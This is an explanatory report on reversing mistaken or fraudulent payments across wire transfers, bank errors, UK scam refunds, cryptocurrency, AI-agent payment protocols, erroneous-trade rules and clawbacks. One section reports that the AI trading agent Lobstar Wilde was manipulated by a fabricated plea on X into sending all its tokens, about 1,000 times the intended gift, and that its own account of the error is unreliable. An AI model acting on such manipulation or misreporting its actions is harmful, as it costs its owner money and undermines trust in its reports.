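The FBI tells victims that "time is of the essence" but does not break down its results by how long they took to report, so its figures can't show how much a day's delay reduces the chance of recovery. It is still safe to infer that delay makes recovery less likely, because criminals move money on quickly and each move adds another bank that must agree to a freeze. The FBI's earlier guidance limited the international process to transfers of at least $50,000 made within the previous 72 hours. If a similar limit still applies, the 52% for international cases leaves out everyone who noticed too late.

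In a March 2025 case, an older Missouri resident who was buying a property sent more than $1.3 million to an account named in a fraudulent email, supposedly from the title company. The FBI had the account frozen, then learned that its owner was also a victim, whom a scammer had instructed to send $1 million to Hong Kong. Staff had to start a second request there. Criminals who take over a bank account can spread the money further by making 50 or more simultaneous transfers to accounts at several banks.

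Even victims who notice a fraudulent transfer in time may be unable to get an answer from the recipient's bank. In August 2025 a group of home buyers wired more than $449,000 after receiving an email impersonating their lawyers. They told their own bank, and the lawyers separately tried and failed to reach the recipient's bank, the only organisation able to stop the money leaving. That bank confirmed that the full amount was still there, on hold, only when the FBI asked.

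The quickest detection may come from the recipient's bank. The Oregon city had sent its $6 million to the same account as the Missouri buyer. That account was already frozen, so the recipient's bank asked the city's bank whether the payment was valid. Victims who trust the recipient may not look for a problem at all. UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, estimates that people caught in romance scams make around ten payments on average before they realise, according to LBC's *APP fraud losses have fallen by an estimated £73m per year* (2026). By then, the first of those payments probably can't be recalled.

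### Two Citibank errors

A mistaken bank transfer is much harder to undo once the money has left the bank. In August 2020 Citibank, which handled loan payments for the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to send Revlon's lenders about $7.8 million in interest. Because staff had set the payment software incorrectly, it also sent them nearly $900 million of its own money, enough to repay the whole loan three years early. Three people had reviewed the transaction. Citibank found the error the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned it, but others kept about $500 million, and Citibank sued.

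In February 2021 a federal judge in New York ruled that the lenders could keep the money. Under discharge for value, an exception to restitution in New York law, a creditor who receives a mistaken payment of a genuine debt may keep it if the creditor did nothing to cause the mistake and had no notice of it. The payments matched Revlon's debt to the cent, and the judge thought it reasonable for lenders to believe that a bank as sophisticated as Citibank had meant to make them. Like finality, the exception lets creditors safely use a repayment without first investigating why it came.

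An appeals court overturned the ruling in September 2022 for two reasons. First, the lenders had enough warning signs that they should have asked about the payment. Revlon was in financial trouble, its debt was trading far below face value and nobody had announced an early repayment. Second, the exception covers only debts that are already due, and this loan was not due until 2023. Citibank might well have lost if the loan had been due that week. The decision came more than two years after the error, which the bank had detected within a day.

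The second error was about 90,000 times larger. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that Citigroup, Citibank's parent, had credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280 in April 2024. An employee had used a backup screen whose amount field was prefilled with zeros, and a second employee who checked the entry missed the mistake. A third noticed a problem with the bank's balances about 90 minutes after the payment posted, and the bank reversed the credit within hours.

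No money had left Citigroup, so it could correct the entry without anyone's consent. The bank told the newspaper that its other controls would have stopped the payment from going out. In Waghmare and Sufi's terms, it had a record of the earlier balance and the authority to restore it, and no outside party had acted on the change. Citibank had an equally good record of the Revlon payments but no authority over the lenders' accounts.

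### When a bank compensates the payer

Even when a transfer cannot be reversed, the law can require the bank to repay the customer. Under Article 4A, a bank must refund a payment the customer did not authorise, unless the customer is bound by it under their agreed security procedure. The customer should report the payment within 90 days to keep the right to interest, and within a year to keep the right to a refund. US consumers who send money abroad also have a limited right to cancel and get a refund. According to the Federal Reserve, the bank must honour that right even if it cannot reverse the Fedwire payment it sent for the customer.

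Neither rule helps victims of domestic authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which criminals trick people into making a transfer. In October 2024 the UK began requiring banks and payment firms to reimburse many of these victims. It was still the only country to do so in June 2026, according to Seers's *Britain's banks see fraud cases spike after refund rules take effect*. The victim's bank normally pays within five business days, and the receiving bank then pays it half, according to Computer Weekly's *Banks on the hook for £173m in APP fraud reimbursement*. The receiving bank therefore loses money when it lets criminals open accounts, which gives it a reason to look for them.

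Ramsey, in *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, explains that the scheme pays up to £85,000 per claim and that a bank may deduct up to £100. The scheme covers individuals, very small businesses and charities with an annual income under £1 million. It does not cover card payments, international transfers or cryptocurrency, and a bank can refuse customers who took part in the fraud or were extremely careless.

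The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that in the 18 months to March 2026, victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams got back £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in claims that qualified. Banks closed 82% of claims within five business days. However, only 301,500 of about 438,300 claims qualified. UK Finance, which counts a wider range of scams, reports that victims lost £316 million in the first half of 2026, coincidentally the same number, and got back £205.7 million, or 65% (LBC, *Jump in APP scam losses*, 2026). The wider measure gives a better estimate of the share of APP scam losses that victims recover.

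It also makes the improvement look smaller. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams performance report* (2026) shows that banks were already reimbursing 60% of losses by value in the months before the scheme began, because many had signed a voluntary code. Ramsey reports that an evaluation the regulator commissioned from the consultancy Frontier Economics found a larger rise, from 54% to 65% overall. Frontier also found that banks repaid 97% of what the scheme covers. The regulator's figure of 88% is probably lower because it includes some losses that banks need not repay, such as those above the £85,000 limit.

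Banks had warned that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless. They have rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care, which the Payment Systems Regulator treats as a sign that customers are about as cautious as before. That is weak evidence, because a bank may reject a claim only if it can prove extreme carelessness, and a customer can become less careful without being extremely careless.

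It is less certain whether the scheme reduces fraud. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* estimates that losses fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. UK Finance replied that losses rose 19% in 2025 on its own measure. Frontier counts scams by the date of the payment and UK Finance by the date the bank closed the claim, so UK Finance's total for 2025 includes some payments from before the scheme began. Frontier's estimate may be too high, because some people who paid scammers during the scheme's first year had not yet realised it, whereas victims from 2023, the comparison year, had had much longer to come forward. Losses fell most at the banks that had had the most fraud, which suggests that the rules encouraged them to improve, although unusually high figures also tend to fall on their own.

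Reimbursement moves the loss from the victim to the two banks, and the criminal usually keeps the money. The regulator plans to consult on changes in December 2026, partly because similar claims can have different outcomes at different banks. Most companies that let AI agents pay their bills are too large to qualify under the existing rules. A consumer whose agent pays the wrong person by mistake would not qualify either, because the scheme covers only deception. If a fake invoice deceived the agent, the consumer would have to argue that deceiving her software counts as deceiving her.

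## Can a cryptocurrency transfer be undone?

After a public blockchain network confirms a cryptocurrency transfer, only the recipient can send the money back, unless the company that issued the tokens or the people who run the network intervene. The payer usually has no receiving bank to contact, as they would with a wire transfer.

### Why a confirmed transfer has no cancel function

A public blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers keep in identical copies. The operators of these computers, called validators on most newer networks, check each transfer and add it to the ledger. Every balance belongs to an address, which works like an account number, and every address has a private key, a long secret number. To send coins, the holder signs a transfer with the key. Validators accept it if the signature is valid and the balance is large enough, without checking who is paying or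 why.

Suppose a company sends a supplier $500 in tokens twice. The second $500 is now at the supplier's address, and validators will accept a transfer from that address only if it is signed with the supplier's key. The company therefore can't get a refund unless the supplier signs one. If one validator agreed to restore the old balance, the others would reject its version of the ledger.

A transfer can sometimes be reversed for a short time before it is confirmed. On Ethereum, the second-largest blockchain, a sender can replace a pending transfer by signing another with the same sequence number and a higher fee. Recipients of large bitcoin payments customarily wait about an hour, because a rival version of the ledger could still displace the newest entries. Neither kind of reversal is much help to someone who finds a mistake the next day.

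Anyone can look up every past balance on a blockchain, so it meets Waghmare and Sufi's requirement for a record of the earlier state, but no one has the authority to restore that state.

Sometimes there is no recipient who could return the money. *ERC-20R and ERC-721R* (Wang, Wang and Boneh, 2022) describes a May 2022 vote by members of the Juno blockchain to move about $36 million to an address that turned out to contain a typo. If nobody holds the key to an address, only a change to the blockchain itself can free the money.

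### Two mistakes in February 2026

Many cryptocurrency owners do not hold a key. They have an account with an exchange, a company that keeps the coins and records what it owes each customer in its own database. The exchange can correct that database as a bank corrects its books.

On 6 February 2026 the South Korean exchange Bithumb meant to give away 620,000 won (about $425) in prizes. An employee entered the amount in bitcoin instead of won, and the system credited 695 customers with a total of 620,000 bitcoin, worth about $44 billion. 3DTested's *South Korean exchange's $40B Bitcoin mistake* reports that the error stayed within Bithumb's internal database, so no bitcoin moved on the blockchain.

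Bithumb made the error at 7:00 pm and discovered it at 7:20, according to its notice as reported in Bloomingbit's *Bithumb*. Staff began blocking trading and withdrawals at 7:35 and had blocked every affected account by 7:40. Bithumb recovered 618,212 bitcoin, or 99.7%. It did not need the customers' consent to correct its own records, and neither did Citigroup when it removed its $81 trillion credit.

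The other 0.3% was 1,788 bitcoin, worth about $127 million at the same price. Some customers had evidently sold before the block, since the price on the exchange briefly fell 17%, according to a Reuters report in Aletihad. Bithumb promised to cover the shortfall from its own assets and pursued the customers for the rest. Live Bitcoin News' *Bithumb Recovers $40B in Bitcoin After Historic Airdrop Mistake* reported 125 bitcoin still missing. By April the company was taking legal steps over the last seven, according to Miller (2026) in *Bithumb's Payout Error*.

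The second mistake came about two weeks later, on the Solana blockchain. Lobstar Wilde is an AI agent that Nik Pash, an engineer at OpenAI, built to turn $50,000 worth of SOL, Solana's own currency, into $1 million by trading. Strangers created a memecoin, a token that people trade mostly as a joke, named it LOBSTAR after the agent and gave the agent 5% of the supply. Then an X user called "treasure David" wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL for treatment. The agent sent him all the LOBSTAR it had, about 52.4 million tokens.

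Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, reports that the agent transferred 1,000 times the intended number of tokens, worth roughly $250,000. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) values them at about $442,000 and reports that observers suspected a decimal or interface error. The two accounts are consistent, because a thousandth of the tokens would have been worth between $250 and $442, a plausible price for 4 SOL. According to ForkLog, the agent's own posts gave the intended gift as $4, but a language model's explanation of its own mistake is poor evidence of the cause.

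The recipient sold part of the tokens for about $40,000, between 9% and 16% of the valuations. So few people were trading LOBSTAR that a large sale pushed the price down, so the agent could not have sold its tokens at the quoted price either. The recipient reinvested the proceeds and lost money, and an estimate published on MEXC puts what he had left at only a few thousand dollars. Some X users suspected a publicity stunt, and the token's price did rise afterwards.

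| | Bithumb | Lobstar Wilde |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the error | An employee | An AI agent |
| Where the balance was recorded | The exchange's own database | The Solana blockchain |
| Who could take it back | Bithumb | Only the recipient |
| Value sent by mistake | About $44 billion | $250,000 to $442,000 |
| Recovered | 99.7% at first, nearly all later | No reported recovery |

Early detection helped Bithumb because it could block the accounts. Even if Pash had noticed the transfer within a second, he could only have asked for the tokens back. The same would have been true if he had made the transfer himself, and Bithumb could have corrected an AI agent's typing error as easily as an employee's. But Bithumb could only reverse entries in its own database. If a customer had withdrawn the coins to a private address before 7:40, Bithumb too could only have asked for them back.

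### What a stablecoin issuer can do

A stablecoin is a token that its issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar. The issuer writes the program that records the balances, so it can give itself powers over them. Wang, Wang and Boneh quote Paxos, which issued the stablecoin Binance USD, as saying it could create and burn tokens at will, and could freeze and remove the funds of people engaged in illicit activity.

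An issuer that can freeze, burn (destroy) and create tokens can burn the stolen ones and create the same number for the victim, which restores her balance without the thief's key. Freezing alone stops the thief from moving the tokens but doesn't return them to her.

The issuer decides whether to act, and Paxos's statement concerned crime. A company that paid a genuine supplier twice would be asking the issuer to settle a commercial dispute. Even victims of theft may get no help. Protos' *Circle rarely freezes stolen funds but wants reversible transactions* criticises the issuer of USDC, the second most popular stablecoin, for this. A thief can also swap stablecoins for ether, Ethereum's own currency, which has no issuer. The issuer can then freeze only the stablecoins, which now belong to whoever traded with the thief.

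### When validators intervene

Validators can change the ledger if enough of them agree to run new software. In June 2016, an attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million, from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. The fund's rules prevented the attacker from withdrawing the ether for several weeks. In July, most of the network adopted software that moved the ether to a program from which investors could claim it.

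Such a change is a hard fork, meaning that computers running the old software no longer share a ledger with those running the new. The investors got their ether back on the new ledger. A minority objected to rewriting the ledger and kept the old version going as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic, on which the theft was never reversed.

The Sui blockchain faced a similar choice in May 2025, after an attacker drained about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs as a program on Sui. About $61 million had gone to Ethereum before validators stopped processing transfers from the attacker's accounts, according to CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack*. The other $162 million was frozen, but the validators could not return it without the attacker's signature.

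Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* explains how Sui's validators got round this. They voted on an upgrade that let a designated address act as the attacker's two accounts for exactly two transactions. Votes were weighted by stake (the coins pledged to each validator), and the foundation's stake did not count. Validators holding 90.9% of the stake voted yes, and the vote closed after two days. Jakobson's *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users* compares this vote with the DAO vote, but Sui's community did not split in two.

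The upgrade moved the coins to a trust wallet, from which Cetus was to repay its users. The upgrade could recover at most 73% of what the attacker took. Cetus planned to compensate users for the rest from its own treasury and a loan from the foundation.

Seven months later, an attacker found a flaw in the Flow blockchain that let them copy tokens, and used it to make about 88 billion counterfeit FLOW, the network's own currency, along with copies of other tokens. According to Flow's technical post-mortem (Flow, 2026), the copying began at 11:35 pm Pacific time on 26 December 2025. The first assets left for other networks at 12:06 am, and the first alert came at 1:30. Validators halted the network at 5:23, by which time about $3.9 million had left it.

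Flow considered rolling its whole ledger back to before the attack but decided against it. A rollback would have erased every legitimate transfer since then, while exchanges and bridges (services that move tokens between blockchains) would still have had their own records of those transfers. A customer who had deposited tokens at an exchange during the erased hours would have gotten them back in her wallet while the exchange still owed her the same amount. Waghmare and Sufi's file restorations had the same flaw.

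Instead, validators authorised a council to seize and destroy the counterfeits. Flow (2026) announced on 30 January that the council had destroyed 87.4 billion of them. The response also disrupted ordinary users. Nobody could make a transfer for about two days, and when the network reopened, 1,060 accounts stayed blocked, most because their owners had traded with someone holding counterfeit tokens.

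The $3.9 million figure probably understates the loss. Flow's timeline records "significant sell pressure" on exchanges as the attacker sold some of the counterfeits, although Flow argues that exchanges froze them before the attacker could sell them. Traders who bought the counterfeits, or who sold real tokens at the lower price, may have lost money that the figure doesn't include.

All three interventions followed attacks large enough to threaten the network's reputation or its currency, and they could not recover funds that had already moved to another blockchain. Validators are unlikely to vote on reversing a duplicate $500 payment.

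### Tokens designed to be reversible

Wang, Wang and Boneh, then at Stanford University, proposed building reversal into the token. Their ERC-20R modifies ERC-20, the standard format for tokens on Ethereum, by adding a window of, say, four days in which a transfer can be disputed. A victim asks for a freeze, supplying evidence and a deposit. Randomly chosen judges decide within a day or two whether to freeze the tokens, and if they refuse, the victim loses the deposit. If they agree, both sides present evidence in a trial that may last months, after which the judges either return the tokens to the victim or unfreeze them.

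The judges are there to protect recipients. An earlier design by a developer named Eigenmann let the sender recall a payment within 30 days, so a customer could buy a service, use it and take the money back on day 28.

The thief may have moved the tokens before the freeze, so the program traces them. If a thief takes $1,000 and passes $250 to each of two other accounts, the program freezes $500 at the thief's address and $250 at each of the others. If one of those accounts has spent its share, the program freezes that money in the accounts that received it. Some of these recipients will be honest, such as a shopkeeper who accepted $250 for a phone, and they lose the money if the claim succeeds.

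Recipients would therefore hesitate to treat new tokens as theirs. In the Stanford design, someone selling ether for ERC-20R tokens would wait until the tokens were four days old before handing over the ether. Two people swapping one kind of reversible token for another need not wait, because either one could reclaim the tokens they gave if they lost the tokens they received. For this reason, Wang and colleagues call reversibility "viral" and say that once a few important tokens have it, issuers of others will want it too.

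A follow-up paper written with researchers at Circle, the company behind USDC, uses a 24-hour window (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *R-Pool and Settlement Markets for Recoverable ERC-20R Tokens*). Wang and colleagues expect that automated trading and lending services would refuse tokens that a reversal could remove from their funds. They propose a pool that buys such tokens at a discount. If the risk of a reversal looks like 40%, the pool immediately pays $60 for $100 of tokens, and its investors bear the risk. A thief could get a good quote on a clean account, then steal tokens and sell them at that price, so a quote expires as soon as the account sends or receives anything.

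Choosing the length of the window is difficult. The Stanford paper argues that victims often discover thefts quickly, and cites the 2022 theft of over $600 million from the Ronin bridge as an example of the losses. But Ronin's operators took six days to notice that theft, so a four-day window would have closed. A window of more than six days would still have been open, but it would also make every honest recipient wait longer.

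ERC-20R tokens are wrappers around ordinary ones, and an owner can immediately unwrap any that are past the window. This makes a stolen key a harder problem, because an attacker who controls the owner's key, or has hijacked an AI agent that holds it, can unwrap those tokens and then send them away irreversibly. The 2023 design lets an account permanently disable unwrapping, which prevents this attack but also means the owner can never unwrap tokens from that account.

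It is also unclear whether ERC-20R would have helped Lobstar Wilde. A freeze request must include evidence that the transfer was unauthorised, but the agent signed this one with its own key. The judges would have to decide whether an agent's mistake counts as its owner's decision, a question US law has yet to settle for card purchases.

Protos reports that Circle's president, Heath Tarbert, told the Financial Times in September 2025 that the company was considering reversals and saw a tension between transferring money immediately and being unable to take it back. According to Unlock Blockchain, Tarbert's condition was that all parties agree, and Circle's own blockchain, Arc, would add a layer for payments in the opposite direction, closer to a card refund, rather than roll back the original transfers.

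Protos objects that instant finality is the main selling point of stablecoins. This is a strong objection to making every token reversible, because people who rely on finality would lose it, but a weaker one to making reversibility optional. Whether an optional arrangement works depends on when the parties agree to it. A thief will not consent after the theft, but a merchant might accept reversals in advance, as merchants who take cards already do.

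Circle's *Refund Protocol* (2025) describes a program that holds the buyer's payment in escrow for a fixed period. An arbiter can return the money to an address that the buyer named beforehand or release it early to the seller for a fee, but cannot send it anywhere else. Circle admits that a dishonest arbiter could buy goods from the seller, keep them and approve its own refund. The money also earns nothing while in escrow, and each payment costs more to process.

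### How payment systems for AI agents handle refunds

Several new protocols let software pay other software in stablecoins. The best known, x402, was developed at Coinbase, a US exchange, and now belongs to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. An agent asks a server for something, such as a weather report, the server replies with a price, and the agent resends the request with a signed payment. Payments settle in about a second.

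Coinbase states that payments under the two main schemes are irreversible once settled. Under "exact", the buyer pays a known price, and under "upto", the buyer authorises a maximum and the seller collects the actual cost. There are no chargebacks, and a refund is a new transfer that the seller chooses to send. Coinbase presents this as protection for sellers against fraudulent reversals, and acknowledges that buyers must be careful whom they pay.

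As with the duplicate invoice, an agent using this system can pay twice. If a payment is slow to confirm, the server may report it as pending. The network will not process the same signed payment twice, but it can process a new one if the agent gives up waiting and signs again. Coinbase tells developers to check what happened to the first payment before making another. An optional extension gives each payment an identifier so that the server can recognise a repeat, but it is off by default in Coinbase's software.

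In May 2026, developers of x402 added a refundable payment scheme called authCapture (A1igator, 2026, *Add authCapture scheme specification*). The buyer's money can wait in escrow until the seller, or whoever the parties have put in charge, collects it. Until then, it can be returned to the buyer in full. After collection, the seller's side can still refund it up to a set deadline, but the money has left escrow, so somebody has to supply it again (Base, *Refund a payment*). Coinbase's software for buyers accepts the new scheme, but its settlement service does not list it as supported. An agent that can make refundable payments may therefore find few sellers who can accept them.

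MPP, another payment protocol for software, has no refund procedure of its own. According to MPP's *Refunds*, a seller who wants to return a single payment sends the money back. For a series of purchases, the agent can make a deposit from which the seller claims what it is owed. If an agent deposits $10 and the seller claims $3, the other $7 returns automatically when the session closes. The agent gets the $3 back only if the seller agrees, even if the service was useless.

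## When are trades cancelled, and when is pay clawed back?

A stock exchange can cancel a trade, a company can recover bonuses from its executives in some circumstances, and a bankruptcy trustee can recover payments that a company made long before it failed. None of them needs the consent of whoever benefited, because a rule fixed in advance gives them the power. But the rule also limits that power, and most mistakes fall outside its limits.

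### Clearly erroneous trades

US exchanges cancel trades that are "clearly erroneous". The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) defines these in *Rule 7.10. Clearly Erroneous Executions* as trades with an obvious error in any term, such as the price, the number of shares or the choice of security. In practice the price decides almost everything. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, has a similar rule for trades made away from the exchanges. Under FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, an officer compares the trade's price with a reference price, usually that of the last sale before it. The officer can cancel the trade if the two differ by at least these percentages:

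| Reference price or event | 9:30 am to 4 pm | Other hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| $25 to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Over $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 securities within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more securities within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

If a stock last sold at $40 and someone sells it in the evening at $35, which is 12.5% lower, the officer can cancel the sale, but a sale at $37 would stand.

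The daytime column now applies to very few stocks. Most stocks trade within price bands, which exchanges set at a fixed percentage above and below the average price of the previous five minutes. If quotes stay at the edge of a band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses. An officer cannot review a daytime trade made inside the bands, however mistaken it was. Officers can still review some other daytime trades, including those made when no bands were available, those made outside the bands because of a firm's technical fault, and those made during a halt.

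The time limits are short. A FINRA officer generally acts within 30 minutes of learning about a trade, and no later than the start of trading the next day. Exchanges generally give a trading firm 30 minutes from the trade to ask for a review. A firm can usually appeal, but not if FINRA ruled jointly with other markets.

These limits normally expire before the trade settles, which is when the shares and money change hands. Most US stock trades settle on the next business day. Cancelling a trade therefore removes a duty to deliver rather than taking back what was delivered, much as Richmond voided its duplicate payments before they cleared. FINRA can also void several days of trades that relied on the same wrong information about a share issue, but it cannot void trades that have already settled.

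### Three market failures

| | 6 May 2010 | Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | NYSE, 24 January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | Prices across the market collapsed and recovered within minutes | One firm's software sent millions of unintended orders | The exchange skipped 2,824 opening auctions |
| Trades cancelled | 20,761 in 326 securities | Those in six stocks | About 4,341 in 251 securities |
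| Minimum distance from the reference price | 60% | 30% | Generally 5% or 10% |

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the US futures and securities regulators (the CFTC and SEC), shows Accenture's shares falling from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds and then recovering. Dealers who must always quote a price had offered to buy at a penny, never expecting anyone to accept. When the other buyers withdrew, automatic sell orders were filled at that price.

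As the markets closed, officials from the exchanges agreed on a common cut-off, according to *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* by Schapiro (2010), who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They cancelled trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 pm at prices at least 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40. These were fewer than three in every thousand trades made in those 20 minutes. The shares involved were worth $212.4 million at 2:40 prices.

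An investor who sold a $40 share for $16 got it back, but one who sold for $17 did not. The rules set a 10% threshold for an event of this size but allowed officials to choose a higher one. Exchange-traded funds were affected most. According to CFTC and SEC figures, about 11,100 trades in these funds were at least 60% below the 2:40 price, and about 21,700 were between 10% and 60% below it. By choosing the higher threshold, officials left standing roughly twice as many badly priced fund sales as they cancelled.

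Traders also had to wait for the officials to agree before they knew which trades would count. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Change Relating to Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2010) attributed some of the day's confusion to this wait, and approved the fixed thresholds of 10% for five or more securities and 30% for 20 or more. A trade group for investment funds warned that someone could move an event from the 10% threshold to the 30% one by deliberately making a mispriced trade in one more security. The SEC replied that it would pursue manipulation. Even the 30% threshold would have left most of the 21,700 fund trades standing.

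The new thresholds applied two years later to trades by Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all US share trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains that a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. The old code on that server did not count the shares it had already traded, so it kept sending orders. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders became 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

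Knight's error was in the number of shares, and the people on the other side had mostly traded at ordinary prices. Because the fault affected so many stocks, the 30% threshold for cancelling trades applied, and only six stocks had moved that far. The loss was about 7% of the combined value of the positions, so price differences that were mostly too small to qualify for cancellation could add up to a ruinous total. In 2010, Knight had written to the SEC arguing that mistaken trades should be judged by principles rather than numerical thresholds.

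Earlier detection could have saved Knight only by stopping the orders, because a trade made at 9:31 at a fair price would have stood even if Knight had reported it at 9:32. Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

In January 2023 the NYSE itself made the mistake. Its opening auction collects buy and sell orders and sets a single starting price for each stock. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2026), staff left a backup system running overnight, and stray data from it caused the main system to treat 2,824 auctions as already done. Trading in those stocks began without an auction, and some first trades were far from the prevailing price. The exchange announced at 9:48 am that all systems were operational, but its staff did not discover the missing auctions until about 10:09.

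The exchange explained in Fox Business' *NYSE stock trading glitch was ‘manual’ error* (2023) that those first trades were eligible for review because they happened before the day's price bands had arrived. It then cancelled trades that were further from the reference price than the bands would have allowed. Markets Media reports that the exchange processed most of these cancellations the same day and planned to finish the next. A much smaller price error was enough to undo a trade in 2023 than in 2010 or 2012, because the exchange was replacing a missing safeguard rather than choosing a cut-off for a crisis. The exchange also had a conflict of interest, since it was deciding which trades to cancel after its own mistake, but the fixed percentages made this less serious.

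### Why most mistaken trades stand

Suppose a dealer buys 1,000 shares at $20 from someone who meant to ask for $24. To avoid the risk of a falling price, the dealer immediately sells 1,000 shares elsewhere at $24. If the exchange cancels the purchase, the dealer still has to deliver the shares it sold. If the price rises to $26 before the dealer can replace them, it loses $2,000 because of someone else's mistake.

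Gary DeWaal, a lawyer, made the same point after the 2023 cancellations in Katten's *Bloomberg Speaks With Gary DeWaal on NYSE Glitch Implications* (2023). Traders often open or close other positions automatically in response to a trade, he explained, so cancelling that trade leaves them with positions that no longer make sense. Cancellations can also spread the disruption, because some firms limit their trading until they know what positions they hold, as the trading firm GETCO told the SEC in 2010.

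GETCO, Knight and two others therefore proposed a form of compensation in which the trade would stand but the exchange would move its price closer to the market price. In the example, the dealer would keep its 1,000 shares but pay, say, $23. The hedge would stay in place, but a buyer that had offered no more than $20 would have to pay a price it never agreed to, perhaps with money it did not have.

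The SEC continued to allow cancellation but called it an "extreme step", suitable only when the price was so far from the market that both sides should have suspected a mistake. The appeals court in the Revlon case likewise relied on what the lenders should have noticed. A trader who buys Accenture shares for a penny each should suspect a mistake, while one who sells shares to Knight at the market price has no reason to.

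Other firms wanted exchanges to reject mistaken orders before they became trades, and GETCO predicted that price bands would almost eliminate clearly erroneous trades. The exchanges introduced bands, and as the bands prevented more of these trades, the grounds for cancellation narrowed. FINRA (2022) proposed making its rule on clearly erroneous trades permanent and allowing review in fewer circumstances, and the change took effect that October.

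### Overnight trading in 2026

FINRA had not amended its rule again by July 2026, but longer trading hours will expose more trades to it. In April 2026 the SEC's *Order Granting Accelerated Approval of a Proposed Rule Change* allowed Nasdaq to trade 23 hours a day, five days a week, and to apply its clearly erroneous rules at night. NYSE Arca, a sister exchange of the NYSE, has filed a similar plan, according to FindKnowDo's *NYSE Arca Files Plan for 23/5 Overnight Trading*.

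FindKnowDo's *Exchanges Propose Price-Band Protections for Overnight Stock Trading* describes a further proposal by the exchanges and FINRA, for price bands on trading between 9 pm and 4 am. In a letter, the participants in the LULD Plan, the agreement that governs the bands, say they expect both overnight trading and the new bands to begin on 6 December 2026. But overnight trading can start without the bands. If the bands are late, cancellation will be the main remedy for mispriced trades at night, when fewer staff are awake to notice them within half an hour.

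### Recovering executives' bonuses

A clawback takes back money that the recipient may already have spent. SEC Rule 10D-1, adopted in October 2022, requires companies listed on US exchanges to have a policy for recovering executives' bonuses after an accounting restatement, which corrects a material error in a company's published accounts. The company must recover the difference between what it paid and what it would have paid on the corrected figures.

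Suppose an executive received $400,000 because the company reported a profit of $100 million. The company later corrects the profit to $90 million, which would have earned her $250,000. She must repay $150,000, including the part she paid in tax, even if she had nothing to do with the error. The rule doesn't cover her salary, or shares she received just for staying in the job. An older law, section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, applies only to chief executives and chief financial officers, requires misconduct by someone, and leaves enforcement to the SEC.

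The window covers the three financial years before the company needed to restate its accounts. If an error inflated bonuses for six years before anyone found it, the first three years' bonuses fall outside it. Recovery is easiest from executives who still work there, because the company can deduct the debt from bonuses it has not yet paid or cancel shares they do not yet own. It may have to sue those who have left. The company can give up if paying outsiders to enforce the policy would cost more than the amount owed, but only after making a reasonable attempt to recover the money.

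Companies had until December 2023 to adopt these policies, so the record is too short to give a dependable recovery rate. Many restatements leave executives owing nothing, because they do not change the figures that bonuses were based on. Companies must disclose how much executives owe after a restatement and how much remains unpaid, and name any top executive who still owes money after 180 days. These disclosures should eventually show how much companies recover and how quickly.

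### Recovering payments after a bankruptcy

A bankruptcy trustee gathers a failed company's assets for its creditors, and in the US can recover some payments the company made before it failed. One kind is a preference, a payment that gave one creditor more than its share shortly before the bankruptcy. If a customer pays a supplier an overdue $50,000 six weeks before filing for bankruptcy, the supplier may have to return the money and claim it alongside the other creditors. The rule covers payments made in the 90 days before the filing, or in the year before if they went to company insiders. The supplier can keep a payment made in the ordinary course of business.

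The other main kind is a fraudulent transfer, which a company makes either to cheat its creditors or for too little in return while it can't pay its debts. Federal law covers transfers made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing, and state laws often go back further. The trustee can recover these payments even if they were final bank transfers, because the rules that stop a sender from cancelling a transfer do not protect the recipient from a bankruptcy claim.

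The best-known recovery followed the collapse of Bernard Madoff's investment firm in December 2008. Madoff had invented his profits and paid customers' withdrawals with other customers' deposits. Customers who filed claims had lost about $17.5 billion of their deposits. The trustee, Irving Picard, sued people who had withdrawn more than they had deposited. A customer who had put in $1 million and taken out $1.5 million had received $500,000 of other customers' money.

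Innocent customers could keep withdrawals up to the amount they had deposited, because they had given value for that money. In 2014 an appeals court also limited most claims against them to withdrawals made in the two years before the collapse. It relied on a law protecting payments under securities contracts, which Congress passed to prevent one firm's bankruptcy from unsettling trades across the market. Many customers who had withdrawn false profits earlier therefore kept them.

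By the end of 2022, Picard had recovered, or reached agreements to recover, more than $14 billion, about four-fifths of the lost deposits. The estate of one investor, Jeffry Picower, paid $5 billion of that in a 2010 settlement. The legal work cost more than $1 billion, but an industry-funded body that protects brokerage customers paid for it, so the fees did not reduce what victims received. A separate Justice Department fund paid about $4.3 billion to nearly 41,000 victims, many of whom had invested through intermediaries. It made its last payment in December 2024, 16 years after the collapse.

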